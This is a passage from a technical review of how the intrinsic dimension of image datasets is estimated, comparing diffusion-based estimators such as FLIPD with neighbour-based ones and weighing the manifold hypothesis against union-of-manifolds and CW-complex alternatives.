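On a union of a 10-dimensional and a 30-dimensional sphere, the score method also gave separate estimates for the two spheres, 10 for points on the first and 31 for points on the second. When points were crowded into part of a 10-dimensional sphere, it estimated 10 under moderate crowding and 7 under the strongest, while the Levina-Bickel estimates were about 5 and 4. The score method's estimate stayed correct when random errors were added to the network's output, as long as the errors were less than half as long as the score vectors.

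The true dimension of MNIST is unknown. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated it separately for each digit, taking the maximum over 500 images each time.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 113 | 66 | 131 | 120 | 107 | 129 | 126 | 100 | 148 | 152 |

It makes sense that 1, usually a single stroke, has the lowest estimate. The difference between 107 for a 4 and 152 for a 9 is harder to explain, since many people write the two almost alike. It probably reflects some scatter in the maximum. Many of the 500 images gave lower estimates than the one in the table.

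As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with layers of different widths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at widths of 13 to 14, the Levina-Bickel estimate, and 38, the local principal component analysis estimate. It levelled off near 152. However, the autoencoder test by Ong and colleagues supported their own neighbour-based estimate, so such tests do not settle which estimation method is more accurate.

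Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024) got a different figure with a different network in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*. They computed singular values by nearly the same procedure and averaged them over 100 MNIST images. The values dropped sharply at about the 700th of 784, which puts d at about 84. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they found no comparable drop and thought the singular values were hard to interpret. One would expect this if photographs vary a lot in some directions, a little in others and by every amount in between. In an artificial dataset built that way, the singular values declined smoothly, and any cut between "large" and "small" would have been arbitrary.

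### FLIPD and the rate at which density thins out

The algorithm is slow for large images because it uses many noisy copies. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) presents FLIPD, an estimator that requires less computation. It uses the rate at which the density at an image falls as the blurring increases.

Let p be the density of clean images along a d-dimensional set. After blurring at noise level s, the density at an image x is the integral, over all clean images y, of

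p(y) × (2πs²)^(−D/2) × exp(−|x − y|² / 2s²)

If s is small, only images within a few multiples of s from x contribute. In such a small region the set is nearly flat and p nearly constant, and the integral of the exponential over a flat d-dimensional piece is (2πs²)^(d/2). The blurred density ρ is therefore roughly

ρ(x, s) = p(x) × (2πs²)^((d−D)/2)

which scales as s^(d−D). Noise dilutes the probability of each image over all D directions, but nearby images on the set make up for the loss in d of them. For the discs, doubling s divides the density by 2 to the power 781. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

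d = D + ∂ log ρ(x, s) / ∂ log s

An earlier method, LIDL, estimated this slope by training a separate model for each of several noise levels. Kamkari and colleagues needed only one diffusion model, because the rate at which Gaussian blurring changes a density depends only on the shape of that density. The process is the same as the spread of heat, and for it s × ∂ρ/∂s equals s² times the sum of the second derivatives of ρ over all pixels. Dividing by ρ and rewriting the result in terms of the score gives the estimator:

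FLIPD = D + s² × (divergence of the score + squared length of the score)

The divergence is the sum, over all pixels, of how fast the score at a pixel changes with that pixel's value. The formula is easy to check on a flat, evenly filled set. The score at x is zero. Moving a distance h away from the set in a normal direction changes the score by −h/s², so each of the D − d normal directions adds −1/s² to the divergence, while the tangent directions add nothing. FLIPD is then D − (D − d), which is d. Computing the divergence exactly takes about D passes through the network, but a few random probes give a good approximation.

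The theory requires s close to zero, where trained networks become unstable. Kamkari and colleagues therefore computed FLIPD at 50 noise levels and used a program to find the "knee", the bend where the curve of estimates levels off. On a mixture of flat pieces of dimension 10, 30 and 90 in a 100-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error was 1.3, against 20 for local principal component analysis. On flat pieces of dimension 10, 80 and 200 in 800 dimensions, local principal component analysis was almost exact and FLIPD was off by 14 on average, though it still ranked the points correctly. In these tests, the method of Stanczuk and colleagues often returned nearly the full ambient dimension at its recommended settings, and choosing its cutoff at a knee made it much more accurate. These results contrast with the accurate ones in the original paper and suggest that the method depends heavily on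 its settings.

With a plain fully connected network, FLIPD estimated an average dimension of about 130 for MNIST and about 170 for Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing. With a U-Net, the convolutional design that most image diffusion models used at the time, the knee finder gave no sensible result, so Kamkari and colleagues set the noise level by hand. They call this dependence on the network surprising and a limitation.

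They then asked whether the estimates at least rank images sensibly. PNG is a lossless image format, and a busy picture makes a larger PNG file than a plain one. The rank correlations between PNG size and estimated dimension were:

| Estimator | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Stanczuk and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
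| Local principal component analysis | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

FLIPD clearly responds to something real in the images. But the correlations are weak evidence that its values are right, because an estimator that always returned five times the true dimension would produce the same correlations. PNG size also grows with camera noise and fine texture, which may or may not count toward the dimension. The correlation with PNG size weakened as Kamkari and colleagues raised the noise level, which fits the idea that low-noise estimates respond mainly to fine detail.

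The largest test used Stable Diffusion and photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, with 786,432 coordinates each. Stable Diffusion compresses such an image into a latent code of 16,384 numbers and runs the diffusion model on the code. With one random probe, FLIPD took 0.2 seconds per image, whereas computing the score vectors for the older method would have taken 2.5 hours. Among 1,600 photographs, FLIPD gave plain ones the lowest estimates and busy ones the highest. Judged by eye, this ranking seemed to follow the content of the pictures more closely than a ranking by PNG size, which gave more weight to colouring. Kamkari and colleagues assume that compression leaves the dimension unchanged because the encoder and decoder roughly undo each other. They did not test this, and a code that drops fine texture would also drop the dimensions that the texture adds.

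### A proof for curved sets

Kamkari and colleagues' proof that FLIPD is correct covers only flat sets. Earlier work had shown for more general sets that log ρ equals (d − D) log s plus a bounded term. This doesn't quite prove FLIPD correct for those sets, because a bounded term can keep oscillating as s shrinks, in which case its slope never settles.

*On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) fills this gap with a proof that the slope converges to d − D at any point of a smooth manifold, curved or not, where the density is continuous and positive, as long as the data do not spread out too far along the manifold. The result extends to several manifolds of different dimension if there is a minimum distance between them. It does not cover pieces that touch, such as the disc images with no lower limit on the radius. The proof also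 assumes a perfectly learned score and noise that shrinks to zero.

Leung and colleagues also prove a version in which uniform noise from a small ball replaces Gaussian noise. The estimate then becomes the pointwise dimension, which the Levina-Bickel and TwoNN estimators also approximate. So on a smooth set, neighbour-based and diffusion-based estimators approximate the same quantity. If they disagree widely on the same images, at least one is far from its limit.

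### The denoising loss as a dimension estimate

An even simpler estimator is the network's error in predicting the noise. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, measure noise in units of s, so its variance is 1 in every direction. In a tangent direction, the noisy image could equally well be a neighbouring clean image, so the best prediction is zero and the average squared error is 1. In a normal direction, the network can determine the noise exactly from the distance to the set, so the error is 0. Summing the errors over all directions gives d.

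Real data may have some thickness, a small spread t in every normal direction. Part of the distance from the set then comes from the data and not from the noise, and the lowest possible loss rises to

d + (D − d) × t² / (s² + t²)

The extra term vanishes when s is much larger than t, and the estimate approaches the ambient dimension D when s is much smaller than t. Yeats and colleagues derive the same lower limit for the average value of FLIPD. They expect the estimator to be biased upwards because an imperfect network can only have a higher average loss on new images than a perfect one.

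On five synthetic sets of 2,000 points each, the average error in estimated dimension at the best noise level was 3.2 for the denoising loss and 4.3 for FLIPD, both with a transformer. The average error of the Levina-Bickel and TwoNN estimators was about 20. The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of method. On a 32-dimensional torus, with the same data and noise level, the denoising-loss estimate was off by 4 with a transformer and by 29 with a fully connected network.

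Yeats and colleagues also applied the two diffusion estimators to 100 cat pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated at 256 by 256 pixels. At the lowest noise levels, the estimates included most of the latent code's 16,384 dimensions, and at the highest they fell to zero. The estimators agreed closely on which pictures had more dimensions, though FLIPD's estimates were higher on average. The estimated dimension depends on the noise level, so these results do not give a single number for the dimension of a photograph.

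### Why the estimates for MNIST differ tenfold

For MNIST, the published estimates cover more than an order of magnitude.

| Method | Estimate | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Levina-Bickel, Pope and colleagues | 7 to 13 | average over images, k from 3 to 20 |
| Levina-Bickel, Stanczuk and colleagues | 13 to 14 | k = 20 and k = 5 |
| Local principal component analysis, Stanczuk and colleagues | 38 | neighbourhoods of real images |
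| Singular values, Ventura and colleagues | about 84 | drop in an average over 100 images |
| FLIPD, Kamkari and colleagues | about 130 | average over images |
| Singular values, Stanczuk and colleagues | 66 to 152 | maximum over 500 images per digit |

Neighbour-based methods do not always give lower estimates than diffusion models. The curvature-corrected local method in the 2025 survey of estimators gave 85 for the digit 1, more than the score method's 66. Some of the difference comes from comparing averages with maxima, but FLIPD's 130 is an average, so most of the gap remains. The gap matters less for the off-manifold explanation than it may seem to, because even at d = 152 about four fifths of the 784 directions around a digit are normal to the set.

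Radio images of galaxies show a similar pattern. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife, 2025) reports score-based estimates much larger than the neighbour-based ones, which lay between about 8 and 40. This is weak support, however, because the study used only 328 noisy copies of each 5,184-pixel image, and 328 score vectors can identify at most 328 normal directions.

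Having too few images lowers neighbour-based estimates but, judging by the artificial images, doesn't explain a tenfold gap. At a true dimension of 100, the Levina-Bickel estimator returned 34 to 40. Its estimates of 13 to 14 for MNIST fall between those for artificial sets of dimension 10 and 20, so the dimension of MNIST would be below 20 if digits behaved like squares and blobs. But digits are probably much less evenly spread, since many people write a 1 in nearly the same way and few write an 8 alike, and uneven density lowers neighbour-based estimates in high dimensions. It is unknown whether this effect could reduce an estimate from 130 to 13.

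The noise level can push diffusion estimates the other way. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, calculated what FLIPD and LIDL return on flat sets when the noise is small but not zero. For data with a normal distribution, their formula implies that at the centre a direction in which the data have spread σ counts as

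σ² / (σ² + s²)

of a dimension. It counts as nearly 1 if the spread is much larger than the noise, as one half if the two are equal and as nearly 0 if it is much smaller. This is the thickness term again, and it does not distinguish a meaningful variation from a trivial one. Suppose that digits had 13 substantial dimensions and that the data also varied slightly in the other 771 directions, with a spread of 0.42 times the noise level. FLIPD would return about 130. Such small variation might come from the scanning of the handwriting or the rounding of grey levels, and whether it belongs to the image set depends on the scale one cares about.

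Lowering the noise further does not solve the problem. Tempczyk and colleagues point out that pixel values are discrete, so noise much smaller than the steps between them gives no information about the set, and that training has limited precision. The formula is also inaccurate for outlying images. In one dimension, with a noise variance of 2% of the data variance, it gives 1.15 at a point three standard deviations from the centre, instead of the true value of 1.

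Network error can make the estimate too high or too low. A network that fails to remove noise in some normal directions makes the loss too high. A network that has memorised its training images makes the estimate too low, because its score near a training image points back to that image from every direction, as if the image set were isolated points of dimension zero. A perfect fit to a finite training set would do this at low noise. Diffusion estimates are therefore useful only because networks fill in the space between training images, and they depend partly on how each network does so. The fully connected network's error of 29 on the torus shows how large this effect can be.

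The most direct way to separate these causes is to take a generator with a known number of free latent entries, as Pope and colleagues did with BigGAN, and have it produce digits. If neighbour-based estimates keep climbing as the number of images grows from thousands to millions, undersampling is lowering them. The number of free latent entries caps the true dimension, so a diffusion estimate above it must be wrong. On real digits, one can plot the diffusion estimate against the noise level. The estimate stays flat over a range of noise levels if the digits form a thin set of fixed dimension, but rises steadily as the noise falls if the set has thickness.

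The denoising loss also allows a test that needs no generator. Averaged over images that the network has not seen in training, the loss cannot fall below that of a perfect network, so at a given noise level it is an upper limit on the number of directions in which the data vary by much more than the noise. If a better network brought the loss on unseen digits down from around 130 to 40, the earlier estimate would have been mostly network error. If networks of very different design all stopped near 130, the digits would vary in about that many directions, and the neighbour-based estimates would be too low at that noise level.

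## One manifold or many pieces of different dimension

A single dimension for a whole dataset, such as 26 for CIFAR-10, makes sense only if the images lie on one manifold. The manifold hypothesis is that the support of the image distribution is a manifold M of dimension d inside D-dimensional pixel space, with d much smaller than D, or at least that most images lie close to such an M. This implies that the dimension is the same at every image and that a flat d-dimensional piece approximates the set near every image. Researchers have found reasons to doubt both claims.

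### What a test of the hypothesis has to specify

Any finite collection of images fits on some manifold if the manifold may twist without limit, so a test has to limit the twisting. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, fix a dimension d, a largest volume V and a smallest reach τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A sheet that folds back to within 0.2 of itself has a reach of at most 0.1. A lower limit on the reach therefore rules out both sharp bends and places where the manifold nearly touches itself.

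Fefferman and colleagues assume that the data lie in a ball of radius 1, and they measure the fit by the mean squared distance from a random image to the manifold. Given a tolerance ε, their algorithm returns one of two answers:

- Some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C fits the data with an error of at most Cε.
- No d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ fits the data with an error of at most ε/C.

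Here C is a constant that depends only on d. In borderline cases both statements are true, so either answer is acceptable. Otherwise the algorithm is right with a probability that the user chooses.

The number of images the test needs does not depend on the number of pixels, but it grows with V/τ^d and with 1/ε². For d = 26, a reach of 0.1 and the volume of a 26-dimensional sphere of radius 1 (about 0.006), V/τ^d is about 6 × 10^23. The computing time grows exponentially with V/τ^d multiplied by the sample size. The 2013 paper consists of proofs and has no experiments section. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, add that the paper leaves out the values of key constants, which makes the test impossible to use in practice.

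Even a positive result would not fully establish the hypothesis. The test checks whether the data lie near a manifold, but data can lie near a manifold without filling it, as a curve on a surface does. A good fit at d = 40 would be compatible with images that vary in 5 ways in some places and 40 in others.

### Small patches and the Klein bottle

The best evidence for a manifold in natural images comes from 3-by-3-pixel patches of photographs. In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2007) studied high-contrast patches, each a point in nine dimensions, and found that the points are densest near a two-dimensional surface with the topology of a Klein bottle, the closed surface formed by joining the two ends of a tube after flipping one of them.

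Simple polynomials show where the flip comes from. Let u be the position within the patch measured along a direction θ, and let the brightness be

cos φ × u² + sin φ × u

At φ = 90° the patch is an edge that brightens steadily in the direction θ. At φ = 0 it is a stripe, dark in the middle and bright on both sides. Adding 180° to θ changes the sign of u, which reverses the edge but leaves the stripe unchanged. The angles (θ + 180°, φ) therefore give the same patch as (θ, −φ). As θ runs from 0 to 180° and φ runs through the full circle, the patches form a tube whose ends are joined with φ reversed.

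A Klein bottle has two dimensions, far fewer than the nine of the space of 3 by 3 patches. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* extends the finding to somewhat larger patches, identifying a subset of 8 by 8 patches with the topology of a circle and a subset of 9 by 9 patches with the topology of a Klein bottle. But these results describe selected patches. The online introduction *From Loops to Klein Bottles* explains that researchers first discard the nearly constant patches, which would otherwise dominate the statistics, and that only the densest part of what remains lies near the Klein bottle.

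A low-dimensional surface for patches can also leave whole images with many free dimensions. Even if every patch lay exactly on the surface, each would take four numbers to describe (two angles, a mean brightness and a contrast) instead of nine. A grey image of 30 by 30 pixels divides into 100 such patches, so it would still have up to 400 free numbers out of 900. Reducing this further requires knowing how the patches in one photograph depend on each other, which studying patches one at a time cannot show.

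The discarded low-contrast patches matter too, and they are common because photographs contain a lot of blank sky and wall. As contrast falls to zero, the two angles stop having any effect and the Klein bottle shrinks to a point, the flat grey patch. Patches of every contrast at one mean brightness therefore form a cone with a Klein bottle as its base. The cone does not look like flat space of any dimension at its tip, so the patches fail to form a manifold exactly where the filter removes them.

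### Sharp edges and missing tangents

Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, dispute that the image set looks flat close up. They treat an image as a function on the plane, without pixels, and study families such as a disc in all possible positions. Take an edge of length ℓ with a brightness step of h across it, and shift it sideways by a small distance t. The brightness changes by h on a strip of area ℓt and nowhere else, so the L2 distance between the two images is

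h × √(ℓt)

On a smooth curve, the distance would be proportional to t for small shifts, and dividing it by t would give the speed. Here, dividing by t gives h × √(ℓ/t), which grows without limit as t shrinks. The set therefore has no tangent at any image in which an edge can move, and Wakin and colleagues note that describing the family with different parameters does not help. Ignoring the pixel grid, shifting a disc of radius 4 and grey value 0.5 by one pixel moves the image a distance of 2.0, and shifting it by four pixels moves the image only 3.9.

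Blurring the images removes the problem, because a blurred edge changes gradually as it moves. At each amount of blur, the images form a smooth set with a tangent plane at every image, but the plane depends on the blur. For the moving disc, halving the blur rotated the plane by 26 degrees, and further halving keeps rotating it into new dimensions.

Real images have pixels, which average the light over a small area and so blur it slightly. Wakin and colleagues say that the turning must therefore stop, but only at the finest scale. The pixelated disc images do have tangents, since a shift by a hundredth of a pixel changes the rim pixels in proportion. However, the tangents describe only moves of less than about a pixel. If someone follows the tangent for rightward motion as far as a two-pixel move would require, pixels on the right-hand rim rise to at least twice the brightness of the disc,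 while the columns beyond, which the moved disc would cover, stay dark, so the result is not a disc. A claim that an adversarial change points along the image set or away from it therefore needs a stated step size.

The square-root law also affects dimension estimates. All discs within distance r of a given disc have a position and radius within roughly r² of it, so their number grows like (r²)³ = r⁶. An estimator that counts neighbours, such as Levina and Bickel's, should therefore return about 6 for this three-dimensional set if neighbouring images differ by more than a pixel's shift. It should return 3 only if the sample is dense enough to include smaller shifts, and two photographs in a dataset almost never differ by so little. Sharp edges may raise neighbour-based estimates, while uneven density and small samples lower them, and the net effect for photographs is unknown.

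A test with a tolerance, like that of Fefferman and colleagues, can accommodate sharp edges. Blurring the disc images by a width s moves each one by a squared distance proportional to s, and the blurred set has a reach roughly proportional to √s. One smooth manifold can therefore fit the discs to any accuracy, but cutting the tolerance on squared distance to a quarter roughly halves the reach.

### Separate pieces, one for each class

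The assumption of a constant dimension is easier to doubt. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, point out that we should not expect handwritten 8s and 1s to vary in the same number of ways. They propose that the support is a union of disjoint connected manifolds M1 to ML with dimensions d1 to dL. This contradicts the single-manifold hypothesis only if the dimensions differ, because disjoint pieces of equal dimension still count as one manifold.

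Brown and colleagues first looked for evidence that the pieces are separate. One can probably deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, whereas deforming a 2 into an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. Their test relies on a generator's inability to produce separate pieces when its latent code comes from a normal distribution, as it usually does. A normal distribution gives some probability to every region of the latent space, which is connected. A generator G is continuous, so it maps a continuous path between two codes to a continuous path between two images. The images that G can produce therefore form a connected set. The support of the output is this set together with its limit points, and adding limit points keeps a connected set connected.

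If the true images lie in separate pieces, a single generator must also produce images in the gap between them. It can make these images rare, but it cannot give the whole gap zero probability. Drawing the latent codes from a mixture of several normal distributions does not change this, because the mixture's support is still the whole latent space.

Brown and colleagues therefore trained a separate generator on each class and compared the results with those of one generator trained on everything. Both approaches took the same amount of computation, because a generator that sees a tenth of the images needs a tenth of the training steps per pass. The separate generators have more parameters in total, so as a control the researchers also split the images at random and trained a generator on each group. They used two kinds of network that compress images to a code of 20 numbers and generate images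 from such codes, the Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE) and the variational autoencoder (VAE). They measured error with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image network computes for generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and each is an average over three runs.

| Dataset | WAE, one model | WAE, random groups | WAE, one per class | VAE, one model | VAE, random groups | VAE, one per class |
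|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 110.7 | 155.4 | 81.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 | 100.1 | 125.6 | 87.7 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 93.2 | 115.6 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 | 213.8 | 232.3 | 202.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 | 198.4 | 220.9 | 203.3 |

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, one model per class did best with both kinds of network. On SVHN, the WAE did at least as well with random groups as with classes, but its scores varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the WAE much worse. Brown and colleagues blame the small classes, which have only 500 images each. As support, they write that a single WAE given the class label as an extra input beats the plain one on CIFAR-100, but in their table it scores 206.0, worse than the plain WAE's 145.0. Using a clustering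 algorithm to split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of similar images improved the WAE's score to 134.3 but made the VAE's worse.

A disconnected support, which Brown and colleagues call the "simplest explanation" of the gains, is not the only possible one. The random groups control for the number of parameters but not for variety, since each random group is as varied as the whole dataset and a single class is less varied. Splitting a connected set could probably produce gains too. The set of disc images is connected, since any disc can grow or shrink smoothly into any other. If a separate generator were trained on small, medium and large discs, each would have less to learn and would probably score better than one generator trained on all sizes. A useful control would split a connected set in this way. The scores also can't distinguish an empty gap between two classes from one that contains a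 few images, because both are hard for a single generator.

For natural images in general, the gaps probably do not exist. A camera that pans from a cat to a dog records a natural image at every moment. Dimming the lights on the cat until the picture is black, and then raising them on the dog, gives another continuous path between the two. If CIFAR-10 has gaps, this is at least partly because its makers kept only photographs that show one of ten kinds of object.

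To show that the dimension varies, Brown and colleagues applied the Levina-Bickel estimator to each class separately, and the estimates differed widely across the classes of every dataset except SVHN. They repeated the estimate on random subsets of 1,000 images per class (300 for CIFAR-100), and the results varied far less between subsets than between classes. This rules out random error but not systematic bias, because every subset of a class has the same uneven density and mix of contrasts, which distort each estimate in much the same way. Uneven density alone lowered the estimate for a 20-dimensional sphere from about 15 to about 6, so two classes of equal dimension could easily get different estimates. The diffusion-based method of Stanczuk and colleagues, which copes better with uneven density, provides some independent support. It gave 66 for the digit 1 and between 100 and 152 for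 the other digits.

Brown and colleagues also tested how mixing dimensions in one dataset affects the estimate. They used BigGAN to generate 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all 120 entries of the latent code free, and another 64,000 with only one entry free. The estimates were 22 and 3, although the second set has at most one dimension. For both sets together, the estimate was 5. An estimator that averages reciprocals should give this result, since the mean of 1/22 and 1/3 is about 1/5. The estimate for a mixed dataset therefore lies close to that of its simplest part, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may contain classes whose dimension is much higher than the familiar estimates.

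On this artificial mixture, generators with code lengths of 22 and 3 for the two groups did much better than those with a length of 5 for both. On real datasets, matching the code length to the estimated dimension of each class brought no consistent gain. The score went from 76.9 to 74.5 on MNIST but from 198.8 to 201.4 on CIFAR-10. Brown and colleagues argue that differences of a few dimensions matter little when images have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The lack of a consistent gain would also be expected if the dimensions of the classes barely differed.

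### Dimension that changes within one piece

In a union of manifolds, each piece still has a single dimension. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases where dimension varies within a connected piece, which they call realistic.

The discs show how such variation arises. If each image can contain no disc, one disc or two discs of any size, the blank image has no free parameters, an image with one disc has three, and an image with two separate discs has six. Shrinking the second disc to nothing continuously turns a six-parameter image into a three-parameter one, and shrinking the remaining disc leads to the blank image. A small disc also disappears continuously when it slides behind a larger one. The images therefore form one connected set with no single dimension.

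Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that natural images generally form a CW complex. A CW complex is a set made of cells, which are bent copies of solid balls of different dimensions, glued together so that the edge of each cell lies in cells of lower dimension. A filled square, for example, has one two-dimensional cell, four sides and four corners. A CW complex is one kind of stratified set, a connected set made of pieces of different dimension. Wang and Wang also let probability concentrate on the lower-dimensional cells, so images with one disc can be common even though they lie on the edge of the much larger set of images with two.

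Wang and Wang tested the idea on 50,000 images of 16 by 16 pixels, each showing a rectangle and a disc. One number controls the rectangle's size and position and another controls the disc's, so the set has at most two dimensions. Projected onto a plane, the images fill out a surface crossed by dense curves. The local dimension estimate was below 1.5 for the 27% of images that lie along the curves. Wang and Wang attribute the drop to images in which one shape hides the other or lies outside the frame, so that only one number still affects the image.

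They then looked for the same effect in photographs with an indicator based on the Levina-Bickel estimator. Let m be the reciprocal of the estimate at one image, computed from its k nearest neighbours. The indicator is

I = (k − 1) × (variance of m) / (mean of m)²

where the variance and the mean run over all images. On a single manifold of dimension d, m is an average of k − 1 logarithms, each with mean 1/d and variance 1/d². Its variance is therefore 1/((k − 1)d²), and I equals 1 whatever the value of d. If the dimension differs between images, m also varies because 1/d varies. This part of the variance does not shrink as k grows, so I rises with k. For the rectangle-and-disc images, I was 3.55 at k = 20, 8.55 at k = 50 and 17.25 at k = 100. A set with 27% of its images in one dimension and 73% in two would give about 3.4, 7.1 and 13, so the change in dimension accounts for most of the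 effect.

At k = 100, the indicator was well above 1 for every class tested in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with MNIST closest to 1. It was about 1 for random points on ellipsoids. This is decent evidence that the images of one class do not spread smoothly over one manifold, but weaker evidence that their dimension changes. The indicator would also rise if uneven density and contrast biased the local estimates by different amounts at different images, and the ellipsoid comparison does not rule this out because its distributions are smooth. The derivation also requires k to be a small share of the sample, but 100 neighbours are a fifth of a CIFAR-100 class.

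Wang and Wang's reasons for expecting the dimension to change are more persuasive, because they need no estimator. An object can leave the frame or be blocked from view by another, and its position and shape then stop affecting the picture. A portrait may or may not include a beard, and a deep shadow can hide everything inside it. A distant school bus is a few yellow pixels, whatever its details. Sometimes the dimension only nearly drops. When just the tip of the setting sun shows above the horizon, the sun's radius barely affects the pixels. Wakin and colleagues had already described a related case, in which the number of tangent directions changes abruptly when a hidden face of a rotating cube comes into view.

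A single generator can produce such a set, but only if the pieces are connected. Wang and Wang prove that ReLU networks turn a smooth distribution of codes into a distribution on a CW complex. Diffusion models may reproduce such sets less accurately. Wang and Wang trained one on pictures made of four handwritten digits. In half of the pictures only the 8 varied, and in the other half all four digits did. A classifier that separated the two kinds perfectly on real examples assigned 55.8% of the generated pictures to the simpler kind, instead of 50%. They attribute this to the score being much larger near the low-dimensional piece, which concentrates training on that region at the expense of the extra directions. The imbalance is small and comes from one artificial dataset, but it is relevant to any study that uses a diffusion model in place of the image set.

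### Learning and testing stratified sets

*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) has since developed two generators for sets of this kind, one using a mixture of VAEs and the other a diffusion model. It assumes that each data point is a point on one of several manifolds of different dimension, which may cross each other, plus a little Gaussian noise. The paper proves that the speed of learning depends on the dimensions and smoothness of the manifolds, and that with enough data its algorithm recovers the number of manifolds and the dimension of each. This result goes beyond the earlier proof for FLIPD, which required a minimum distance between manifolds.

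Their assumptions do not cover the discs. Each manifold must have no edges, and two manifolds may meet only in a set of lower dimension than either. The disc images break both rules, because the whole set of one-disc images lies on the edge of the set of two-disc images. Optional objects that shrink away or disappear from view are the main reason to expect changes of dimension in photographs, so this is a serious restriction. Martinez and colleagues report tests that include simulations and molecular dynamics data.

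Robinson and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to reject the manifold hypothesis without proposing a replacement. They study token embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent fragments of text. For each token, they count the other tokens within distance r and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold, the slope is the dimension and should stay constant while r is below the reach, so they reject the hypothesis at any token where the slope changes significantly. They also test a weaker hypothesis that allows the slope to fall as r grows but not to rise. In four language models, between 33 and 68 of the 32,000 to 50,000 tokens failed the manifold test, and three of the models also had tokens that failed the weaker one. One true failure is enough to refute the hypothesis for a whole set, but Robinson and colleagues caution that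 they estimated the reach by inspecting the plots. If the true reach is smaller, the failures may mean only that the set bends sharply.

They write that the method suits any collection of points, but they present results only for language models. The reach would be an even bigger problem for images. For the set of images with one disc, the slope should be near 3 while r is smaller than the change a one-pixel shift makes to the image, and closer to 6 above that. The rising slope would count against even the weaker hypothesis, although the set is an ordinary three-dimensional manifold. Strictly, rejecting the hypothesis on this basis would be invalid, because the slope changes at about the reach. But a researcher with photographs does not know the reach, and even the nearest neighbours in any real dataset are probably farther apart than that.

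### Where one brightened pixel lies

Suppose the image set consists of all images with exactly one disc of radius at least two pixels. Brightening one empty corner pixel of such an image by 0.2 moves it off the manifold. The altered image is at distance 0.2 from the set, and the nearest natural image is the original.

If the set also includes a piece made up of images with two discs, again with radii of at least two pixels and without overlap, the altered image is still off the set, in the gap between the pieces. The nearest image with two discs is about 1.6 from the original in L2 distance, so an attack with a limit of 0.5 can't reach it. A single generator trained on both pieces would fill the gap with images of one normal disc and one faint or tiny one. An attack that searches the generator's outputs would find these images and count them as on-manifold.

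If discs may have any size, the altered image belongs to the set, because adding a second disc with a radius of 0.36 pixels inside the corner pixel produces exactly this image. The same holds for each of the roughly 700 pixels that the first disc does not touch. The directions that brighten these pixels are neither tangent nor normal in the usual sense, since one can brighten an empty pixel but not darken it.

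The nearest natural image may also not be unique. If two opposite corners are brightened by 0.2 each, two natural images are equally near, each at distance 0.2, because an image can have at most two discs. One disc has to account for the original, and the other can account for only one corner. The tie remains however faint the two dots are, so the reach is zero. Martinez and colleagues note that this is generally true of sets whose pieces meet. The distance from an image to such a set is still defined, but there may be no unique natural image that an attacker started from or to which a defence should return the input.

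Finally, if we remove the limit on the number of discs, the set includes every pattern of faint bright specks on the empty background, including a typical adversarial pattern that only brightens empty pixels. Photographs do contain distant birds, dust and gravel, and no one can say how many specks are too many. Random speckle differs from a flock of birds mainly in being far less probable, which is one reason some researchers prefer to describe images by a probability density without a sharp boundary.

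## Images as a probability density without a sharp boundary

The discs were drawn by a rule, so one could at least ask whether a speckled image belonged to the set. Photographs may not form a set with a sharp boundary. Camera noise probably gives their support the full ambient dimension D, but stored files round pixel values, which leaves a finite set of points with dimension zero. An estimate between 0 and D, such as 26 for CIFAR-10, can therefore describe photographs only at some intermediate scale.

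### Dimension at a stated scale

Three numbers drawn independently from normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 typically differ from 0 by about 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Their joint distribution is strictly three-dimensional, but its samples look like points on a line to anyone who can't detect differences smaller than 0.3.

At noise level s, the diffusion-based estimators count a direction with variance v as v / (v + s²) of a dimension, on average over the data.

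| Noise level s | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.0001 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
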